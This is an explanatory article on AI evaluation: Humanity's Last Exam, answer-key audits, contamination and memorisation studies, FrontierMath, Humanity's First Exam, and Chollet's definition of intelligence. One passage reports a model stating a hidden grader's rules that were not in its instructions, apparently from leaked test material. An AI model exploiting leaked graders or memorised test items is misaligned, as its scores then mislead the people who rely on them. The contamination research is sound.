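Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, when leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, had the idea after a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing exams were too easy, according to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

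The first paper on the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), described its 3,000 questions and called it "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". A closed-ended question has one correct answer that its author already knows. A year later Nature published a revised version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026). By then the exam had 2,500 questions, and its makers had dropped the claim that it would be the last of its kind.

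### How the questions were chosen

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact short answer.

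One question is how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone attached to one of a hummingbird's tail muscles. Someone who has neither dissected the bird nor read the right anatomical paper is very unlikely to work out the answer.

A computer-science question needs only reasoning. In simplified form, two counters stand on linked points of a network. At each step, one counter, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour of the other counter's point. The candidate has to pick the class of networks in which every possible position becomes equally likely in the long run. The answer is "connected non-bipartite graphs". "Connected" means that the network is in one piece, since otherwise the counters could never leave the part where they started. "Non-bipartite" means that the points can't be split into two groups with links only between the groups. If they could, each counter would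 stay in its own group forever. When a network meets both conditions, the counters can reach every position, and each move is as likely as its reverse, so the positions become equally likely.

Before a question reached a human reviewer, the organisers tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also tried questions without images on two smaller or earlier versions of o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Specialists then helped to refine these, and the organisers and expert reviewers selected the final set and kept some questions private.

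### Why the first scores were low

The filter made low scores at launch almost certain. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%, but the filter had used both models to select the questions. Suppose a student answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a teacher makes a new test from the other 100. If the student gave the same answers again, they would score zero, despite scoring 90% on the original test. Similarly, more than 80% of the attempts to write a question for HLE failed to stump the models, though some may have been earlier drafts of questions that later succeeded.

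Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". The scores were above zero because models answer inconsistently. A model with a 5% chance of solving a question will probably fail it the first time, but still has a 5% chance of solving it when tested again. The researchers therefore warn against treating small changes near zero as progress.

DeepSeek R1, which was not used to filter the questions, scored 8.5% on those without images, about the same as o1 scored on the whole exam. This suggests that the questions were hard for that generation of models in general, not just the ones used in the filter.

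The Nature paper gives no human baseline, so it doesn't show how well people would do on the exam. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* nevertheless reported that "humans excel" while top models struggle. Each contributor could answer their own question, but a specialist in Biblical Hebrew would probably do badly on a question about hummingbird tendons. The University of Sydney (2026) more accurately described the exam as a probe of what current AI systems cannot do.

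Choosing questions that models fail does not ensure that people will find them hard. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that people find easy but models fail. HLE is hard for people because its contributors were asked for specialist questions, not because the questions were filtered for model failures.

### Accuracy and calibration since launch

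HLE also measures something that GPQA ignores, which is whether a model knows when it is likely to be wrong. The model states its confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%. If it is well calibrated, it gets half the questions right when it claims 50% confidence. Testers group the answers by stated confidence and calculate the calibration error:

√( Σ (n / N) × (c − a)² )

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, c is the group's average confidence and a is its accuracy. The sum is over all groups. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for every answer but only 8% of the answers are right, its calibration error is 82 percentage points.

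The table combines results from the Nature paper and Scale Labs' later *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. The models had no tools such as web search.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.1% | Not given |
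| Highest score, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 |

The best score rose from about 8% to 54.8% in less than two years. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy in the Nature paper, but fourteen entries on the leaderboard now score higher.

A model's calibration error can fall because it answers more questions correctly, even if it still reports complete confidence in every answer. The leader in late 2026 is 52 points more accurate than GPT-4o and its calibration error is 50 points lower, about what we would expect if both models reported nearly complete confidence in everything. The second-place model seems less confident. It scored 46.5% with a calibration error of 20, so its average confidence was at most about 67%.

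Some of the rise in accuracy could come from contamination, because developers have had access to the public questions since the release. Scores on the private questions would help detect models that had learned the public ones, but Scale does not publish those scores.

When Phan and colleagues grouped models' answers by length, accuracy rose with length up to about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and then fell. They concluded that letting models reason for longer is not always best. But models may write the most on questions they cannot solve, in which case the extra reasoning would not be causing the failures.

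Tools make the exam easier. A model can run code to avoid calculation errors or search for an obscure paper, and it might find the exam's answers online. The organisers removed questions that GPT-4o and Perplexity's search models could easily look up, but newer models may find answers that those could not. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 57.2% with tools in September 2026.

Later results use different questions. HLE-Diamond, a refined version from the same two organisations, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that models take it without tools. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported these scores:

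| Model | All questions | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |

GPT-6 Astra therefore scored higher on HLE-Diamond without tools than it reportedly had on HLE with tools. The choice of questions is a likely reason, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. For both models, questions like the hummingbird one are now harder than questions like the network one.

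The organisers also maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections. In September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from their private stock. This keeps the exam useful for comparing new models but lowers scores, so HLE-Rolling scores are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

### Wrong and disputed answers

Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong keys. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the remaining 190 are kept, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

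Human reviewers could have removed many of these errors, but they did not have to check the whole solution. They spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Before the release, the organisers had students from leading American universities solve two samples of 200 questions. They revised or removed questions after the first round, and after the second they estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public set.

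In July 2025 FutureHouse reported a higher error rate. It checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Ríos (2025) recounts in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to the rule for selecting questions.

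One disputed question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists had made only a few atoms of this element, which decay in about a millisecond, and theory suggests it would be solid at room temperature. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, an online discussion of the audit, Metacelsus complained that contributors had aimed for "gotchas" instead of deep questions.

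The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disputed about 18%. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed, a rule they compared with FutureHouse's method. They argued that several experts need to discuss each question, because one of them may know a decades-old paper that settles it. They also pointed out that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are not in the literature.

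The point about needing several reviewers is reasonable, but the one about unpublished experiments is weaker, because the Nature paper also describes the answers as unambiguous and easy to verify. If only the contributor's laboratory has seen the evidence, an outsider cannot tell a deep question from a mistaken one.

In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and AI models to check all 2,500 questions on the exam. They accepted 668 as written, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. More than 668 of the original answers may have been right, because the team left questions in the uncertain group when it lacked the expertise to settle them.

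Across eight models, average accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. On questions whose original wording or answer was wrong, it rose by 30 to 40 points. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, between a sixth and a third of the questions compared were faulty, which is broadly consistent with the smaller audits. The team works at Alibaba, which develops its own models, and used models to help find errors, so some corrections may favor answers that models tend to give, though human experts made the final decisions.

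As on MMLU, these errors limit the highest score anyone could expect. If 15% of the exam's listed answers are wrong, a model that scored 95% would probably have learned some of those wrong answers.

### What a high score would mean

The exam's name suggests a more final verdict than its makers claim. They write that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and knowledge of current science, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". The statement appears in both the 2025 and Nature versions of the paper, and Scale repeats it beside its leaderboard.

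A doctorate requires work that HLE's short answers don't test, though Ríos calls the exam a "PhD-level benchmark". A candidate only has to supply the number of tendons in the hummingbird question, while the anatomist who first counted them had to decide that the bone was worth studying, dissect specimens and judge what counted as a separate tendon. Fortnow's oral exam on research papers comes closer to what a doctoral student does.

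Phan and colleagues accept this limit. They excluded open-ended questions so that a computer could mark the answers, and they defend the exam as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers. There is a good case for such a measure, because different laboratories can run the same questions cheaply.

Exam scores also seem to be related to performance on scientific tasks. Artificial Analysis tested models on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 research tasks that agents carry out on a computer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond and 59% on the research tasks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and 34%. The relationship is useful for comparing models, but an exam score does not measure research ability, because a model taking HLE never has to choose which question to work on.

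The exam's makers hoped it would speed the move towards tests of more open-ended abilities. Later in 2025, the same two organisations released one such test, the Remote Labor Index.

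## Do high exam scores show recall or reasoning?

A model gets the same mark for a correct exam answer whether it worked the answer out or remembered it. The difference matters to anyone who thinks general intelligence includes solving new problems, because a model with a good enough memory might pass GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam without that ability.

Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, cites Melanie Mitchell's warning that a benchmark's name can overstate what it measures, so a model that outscores people on it has not necessarily surpassed them at the named ability. HellaSwag, for example, is regarded as a test of common sense, but it only requires a model to pick the most likely ending for a short scene. Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles in one of the Metaculus questions, were also regarded as a test of common sense. In 2021 Yanai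 Elazar and colleagues gave the language model RoBERTa nonsensical versions that people should not be able to answer. It still got at least 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing, so it must have been using statistical clues in the wording.

The charge that exams measure recall can mean three things, each of which predicts different results. The model's training data may have included the question. It may have included many similar questions, so that the model is reusing a pattern. Or the model may be reasoning, but only in subjects where it has a lot of knowledge.

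| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the question | It recites test questions that nobody showed it, or gives the old answer to an altered question | It does as well on questions written after its training |
| It reuses a pattern from similar questions | It fails when a change makes the usual method wrong | It solves problems that no known method had solved |
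| It reasons only where it has much knowledge | It solves a problem in one field but fails one with the same steps in another | It does as well in fields it has barely read about |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model, even on the same exam.

### Models that recite the test

The most direct evidence of recall is a model writing out test questions that it was not given. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for this in four public base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out the next questions in the same test, with their options and correct answers. On a programming test, it also reproduced the misspelling "examble".

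ERNIE recited 34.6% of the 448 GPQA questions with their answers, while the other three models recited none. It scored 59.15% on GPQA, but only 32.81% if every recited question counts as wrong. That penalty is too harsh, because ERNIE would probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them. It is fairer to look at its score on the questions it did not recite:

32.81% / (1 − 0.346) ≈ 50%

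This is about the same as the 50.9% that DeepSeek's base model scored on the whole test. ERNIE scored about 76% on the questions it could recite. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, having seen the questions added about 9 points to ERNIE's overall score, not 26.

The leading American companies don't release the base versions of their best models, so outsiders can't repeat this test on them. A result of zero also doesn't prove that a model never saw the questions, since it may have learned them without reciting them in the test. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable for every kind of contamination. It concludes that contamination can rarely be ruled out, which makes a score weaker evidence of ability. This is a fair objection to any single score on a public test, but it is much weaker for questions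 written after the model was trained.

Tests of practical work can leak too. Qin and colleagues gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a task that required a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it included the exact range of notes for each voice. Those ranges were not in the instructions, but the hidden marking program checked for them. When solving 63 tasks normally, the model stated a hidden rule of this kind in 9 of them, while its predecessor did so in 1.

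### Changing the question

Researchers who cannot inspect a model's training data can test for recall by altering a question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model relying on memory will tend to repeat the old answer when an edit changes the question's meaning, and may fail when an edit changes only the wording. A model that reasons should answer correctly in both cases.

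Early models often failed such tests. Ananya describes one in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62 in base nine, where the answer is 100 instead of 89. It did far better in base ten. In 2024 researchers found that reordering the answer options in tests like MMLU could change the scores of 11 models. That year Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school maths problems to match an older test, GSM8K, and found that accuracy dropped on the new ones. These results are now dated, because most of the models came before those trained to reason at length.

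In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on 16 models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. A language model turned each test problem into a template with blanks, a program to fill the blanks with new values, and a program to calculate the answer. Experts then checked the altered problems from the harder contests.

One of the original problems comes from the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. A circle with centre O and radius R = 13 passes through the corners of a triangle ABC, and a circle with centre I and radius r = 6 touches its three sides. The lines IA and OI are perpendicular. Contestants had to find AB × AC.

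A theorem of Euler's gives the distance between the two centres as OI² = R² − 2Rr. Since the angle at I is a right angle and OA = R, Pythagoras gives IA² = R² − OI² = 2Rr. In any triangle, AB × AC = IA² + 4Rr. The answer is therefore

AB × AC = 6Rr = 6 × 13 × 6 = 468.

In the altered version, the radii are 89 and 22, the problem is in Spanish, and the correct answer is 6 × 89 × 22 = 11,748. A model that had only memorized the original answer would output 468. But a model that had memorized the formula 6Rr could answer correctly without deriving anything, so this alteration can detect a memorized answer but not a memorized formula.

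The table shows the average scores of the 16 models.

| Test | Original | Altered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less widely used) | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 79.3% | 79.4% | +0.2 |

All 16 models did worse on the rewritten AIME problems, and the drop was twice as large for the contest that had been public a year longer. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the original problems. Their control, Beyond-AIME, shows that rewriting does not always make hard problems harder, but it may still have made these AIME problems harder.

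Two of the failures show why that matters. In one, a problem about colourings of an octagon was altered to use a 12-sided polygon. Gemini 3 Pro handled the cases with up to four purple corners correctly but made a mistake at five. A 12-sided polygon has more cases, so people would make more mistakes on it too. The other failure is better evidence of a reused pattern. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid, then treated a 1 × 2 grid as if it were 2 × 2, although the smaller problem is much easier.

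The models still solved 70% of the altered AIME 2024 problems, so familiarity can explain only part of their original score. Altering the graduate-level science questions in GPQA made no difference to their performance. This result gives no sign that the models depended on remembering GPQA's exact questions, but Cheng and colleagues do not use it to measure familiarity, and the altered answers were validated by language models rather than by a program. *GeoLaux* (2025) also found no significant change in performance after researchers altered the numbers in 159 geometry problems, and the models almost never gave the old answers.

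Models fail more clearly on altered versions of famous puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes "unpuzzles", famous puzzles changed to make them trivial, such as a river-crossing puzzle in which the boat can carry everyone at once. Even models trained to reason gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. They did better when the researchers put the same easy problem in an unfamiliar setting, so the familiar wording was misleading them. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar result. Models were nearly perfect on 25 well-known logic puzzles but did significantly worse than people on 149 altered versions.

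Models of late 2026 still show some of this. Qin and colleagues repeated a test that makes small changes to 89 programming tasks, such as requiring lowercase file names. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. A programmer who understood the original task would rarely find lowercase file names difficult.

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) altered multiple-choice tests by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model could no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer. On MMLU, the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, which is trained to reason, fell from 89% to 65%, while that of the older GPT-3.5 fell from 66% to 9%.

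GPT-3.5 scored below the roughly 25% that guessing would have earned, so it must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". On the altered questions, models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and half on a university-entrance exam that had never been public. Contamination may account for the difference between those two losses, but it can hardly explain the loss on the unpublished exam. A bias against "none of the others" probably explains part of that loss. The altered questions are also harder, because a candidate has to rule out every other option.

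The options in multiple-choice questions can reveal the correct answer even without contamination. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often choose the right option on popular benchmarks without seeing the question. It proposes removing the options and having another model compare the tested model's free-form answer with the correct one.

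### Does GPQA measure retrieval?

One argument that GPQA tests knowledge more than reasoning rests on its "Google-proof" design. Skilled people from other fields scored only 34%, even with access to the web. The argument is that these people were clever, so they must have lacked specialist knowledge that an ordinary search could not supply. On this view, a high score shows that a model retrieves such knowledge better than a search engine does, but not that it reasons better than people.

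The question about two quantum states fits this argument well, since answering it takes one formula and one division. But specialists scored only 65% in their own field, so knowing the subject was often not enough. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length, scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o. A gain that large would be surprising if the test only measured stored facts, unless the extra reasoning mainly gives a model more chances to recall the right fact.

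Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *IsoSci*, tested that possibility with 144 pairs of science problems. The two problems in a pair need the same steps but different knowledge. In one pair, the first problem is to find the pressure of a gas from its amount, temperature and volume, and the second is to find the pH of a weak acid from its concentration and strength. In both, the solver has to recall a formula, insert the numbers and calculate.

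The researchers compared models that reason at length with standard ones, or the same model with its reasoning switched on and off. They argued that if reasoning helped with the steps themselves, it should help with both problems in a pair. In 63 of the 69 pairs where reasoning helped at all (91.3%), it helped with only one problem. They concluded that on short science problems, reasoning works mainly as a longer search for knowledge.

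The figure exaggerates the role of knowledge. Suppose a model solves the gas problem without reasoning but fails the acid problem until reasoning fixes its arithmetic. The method attributes this gain to knowledge, because the gas problem left no room for improvement. Abdaljalil and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound. Most of the models they tested were also small or already old, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

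There is better evidence that knowledge helps models reason. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real people and places in documents with fictitious ones and tested nine models on questions about the text. All nine did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names. On questions about time, five models' scores fell by between 4.4% and 15.6%. The text contained everything the models needed, so familiarity with the real subjects must have been helping them.

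People also reason better about subjects they know, so dependence on prior knowledge is a matter of degree. A high GPQA score shows that a model has specialist knowledge of three sciences and can apply it over a few steps, but not how well it would perform on a subject that barely appeared in its training data.

### Problems written after the training

Mathematics contests supply new problems every year. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) collects results showing that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on the 2026 AIME. On final-answer questions drawn from mathematics papers of June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 84% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70%. GPT-5.5 was already in use in May, so it could not have learned those answers during training.

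An exam problem can be new to a model but still resemble problems it has seen. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school maths problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need real reasoning to solve a fourth problem, while the second may need little more than "muscle memory" to solve its 10,001st. The AIME has changed little in style for decades, so a perfect score on a new AIME exam is strong evidence that a model didn't memorize the answers, but weaker evidence that it didn't reuse familiar patterns.

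Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath is a better test of whether a model is reasoning or recalling, because expert mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems for it and kept nearly all of them unpublished. The hardest group, Tier 4, has 50 problems meant as short research projects. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who contributed to Tier 4, explains that each answer must be a single exact number with at least about 20 digits. A computer can mark such an answer, and a model is very unlikely to guess it.

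Models solved about 2% of the problems when Epoch launched the benchmark in late 2024. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had reached 24.8% on the three easier tiers by September 2025 and had the top score on Tier 4, 8.3%. Epoch had suggested that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a Google system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems in May 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on Tier 4, according to the AGI Society.

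Part of that rise comes from correcting the test. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems, then revised 135 of the original 350 and removed 12. Scores from before the June 2026 correction are therefore probably too low. Any advantage OpenAI might have gained by helping to fund FrontierMath cannot explain most of the progress, because Anthropic, a competitor, reached about 90% with Claude Fable by the summer.

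A model can, however, reach the right number without being able to prove it, for example by extending a pattern it noticed in small cases. On TCSAlgBench, which requires research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, GPT-5.5 scored 18.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.5%. The problems and scoring differ from those of final-answer tests, so the gap does not cleanly measure how much harder proofs are. But it does show that a model can score 100% on a contest and still be unable to produce most of the research-level proofs this benchmark requires.

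### Proofs of problems that nobody had solved

Later systems produced proofs that no person had found. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

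No model could have remembered these proofs, because they did not exist before models produced them. They therefore refute the general claim that AI can only repeat answers it has read. They also rule out the simplest version of pattern reuse, in which a model puts new numbers into a known solution. Human proofs also combine known techniques in new ways, so the objection that a model's proofs only do this does not distinguish models from mathematicians.

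We can't infer from the proofs how a particular model got a particular exam score. ERNIE recited a third of GPQA, and proofs by OpenAI's systems have no bearing on that. Even within one company, the proofs and the exam scores may come from different models. The AGI Society points out that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Astra only formalized and checked the proof.

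Models may also reason well only in subjects they know a lot about. Mathematics is a very favourable subject for AI because models have read an enormous amount of it and computers can check many of the answers during training. Even if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be little evidence of how well it would reason in a field with few books and no way to check the results. The organisation behind ARC-AGI, a series of tests of learning, likewise holds that current models' reasoning depends on knowledge of the domain.

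A proof also shows what a system can do at its best. Suppose a system finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts and a proof checker rejects the other 999. The proof is just as valid as if the first attempt had worked, but the system would score about 0.1% on an exam of similar problems that allowed one attempt at each.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam to measure how reliably models do things that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front ones have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names, layout or the order of the clauses.

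The researchers wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of their test models got wrong. Four people then answered each original question using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and its group of four versions stayed in the exam only if at least three people answered correctly. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. From those answers, the researchers calculated each model's chance of getting all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

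| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Some drop is unavoidable. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get 16 in a row only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The best models do better because their mistakes are concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the other half from questions it got right on only some tries.

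Memorization explains little of this inconsistency. The originals were as new to the models as the variants, and the better models scored about equally well on both. In 73% of wrong answers, the model misread the picture, for example by miscounting overlapping objects such as keys on a ring. In 8%, it missed a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. These mistakes made up less than 1% of all answers, though most of the questions were not designed to provoke them.

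The exam also provides evidence that models reason on some tasks. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for 16 correct answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions. A model that had stored the answers would not have needed the extra steps. On visual questions, the score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%, so more reasoning did little to correct the model's misreadings of the pictures.

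The results do not show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody tested whether the same person could answer all four versions of a question correctly four times. On the original questions that stayed in the exam, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. People were also worst at some of the things models did best, such as logical deduction. When the researchers asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people answered with the name of a real treaty.

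## Learning new tasks as the definition: Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

A model that can work out the answer to a new exam question may still have needed far more practice than a person to become that good. Neither exams nor benchmarks of paid work measure this practice, and some researchers think that omission is a serious mistake. They see intelligence as the ability to adapt to new situations, and skill as only a product of that ability. Goertzel's book also emphasized adaptation, but testing it requires a more exact definition than the book gave.

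### Intelligence as adaptation

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, looked for such a definition with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. After comparing dozens of definitions from psychology, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, summarised intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the summary into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

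- Υ(π) is the intelligence of π, the agent, which can be a program or a person.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. (Majumdar used the same letter for a mix of tasks.)
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ.
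- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex one and nothing in the simple one scores 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. A basic learner that earns half the reward in the simple one and nothing in the complex one scores 0.5 × 2⁻³, or about 0.06, over 60 times as much. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, would get a very low score for the same reason.

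Majumdar showed that a verdict on AGI can depend on the mix of tasks. Legg and Hutter fix the mix by giving simpler environments more weight, so a tester cannot choose it to favour a particular system. But hardly anyone would choose that mix to test whether a machine could match people. Legg and Hutter concede that people might not score especially well, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. They present the formula as a definition and leave practical tests to later work.

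The formula also ignores what the agent knew beforehand and how much computing it uses. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, makes such limits central to his definition of intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must manage its limited speed and memory. New tasks can be about anything and arrive at any moment, and a late answer may be worthless. A doctor on a busy night in an emergency department works under similar conditions.

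For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", so a program that sorts every list perfectly has no intelligence, however useful it is. Wang's definition also requires only that a system try to adapt, not that it succeed, because a system can adjust sensibly to its past experience and still fail when the future turns out differently. This makes the definition hard to use as a test, since a score measures only results. But it does point to a real weakness of language models, which Altman had named in GPT-5. Developers usually stop changing a model's internal parameters once training ends, so the model keeps what it learns while working only as long as it has its notes.

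### How developers can buy skill

The best-known definition of this kind comes from François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine because its developers can produce that skill by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data.

Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge of that task. If an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the program can solve the puzzle, but only the engineer has shown any intelligence.

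Developers can also give a program skill at a task by supplying large amounts of data. Chollet imagines a program that stores an enormous number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough stored situations it could beat anyone, yet it would be useless at a different game. OpenAI trained a real example, OpenAI Five, on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2. Five beat top players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

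Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. Chollet thinks this is why researchers once expected so much from a computer that could play chess at champion level. A person needs planning and learning to play well, but a computer can win by searching through moves.

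### Dividing by priors and experience

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The credit for one task is roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the full formula averages this over a range of tasks:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it.
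- C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers all such courses, so a system that often fails to reach the level loses credit.
- GD, the generalization difficulty, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that the system could not get from its starting state and the simplest program that did perfectly in training.
- P, the priors, is the share of the solution that was in the system from the start.
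- E, the experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game and end up with the same win rate. For both, the generalization difficulty is 0.6 and the priors are 0.1. The first system learns from relatively few hands, so its experience is 0.3. The second needs many more, and its experience comes to 1.1. If θ and ω are both 1 and the training always works, their scores are

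0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 and 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5.

The two systems would tie in a tournament, but by Chollet's measure the first is three times as intelligent on this task. If developers had programmed almost the whole strategy into a third system, its generalization difficulty would be close to 0, and so would its intelligence score, however well it played.

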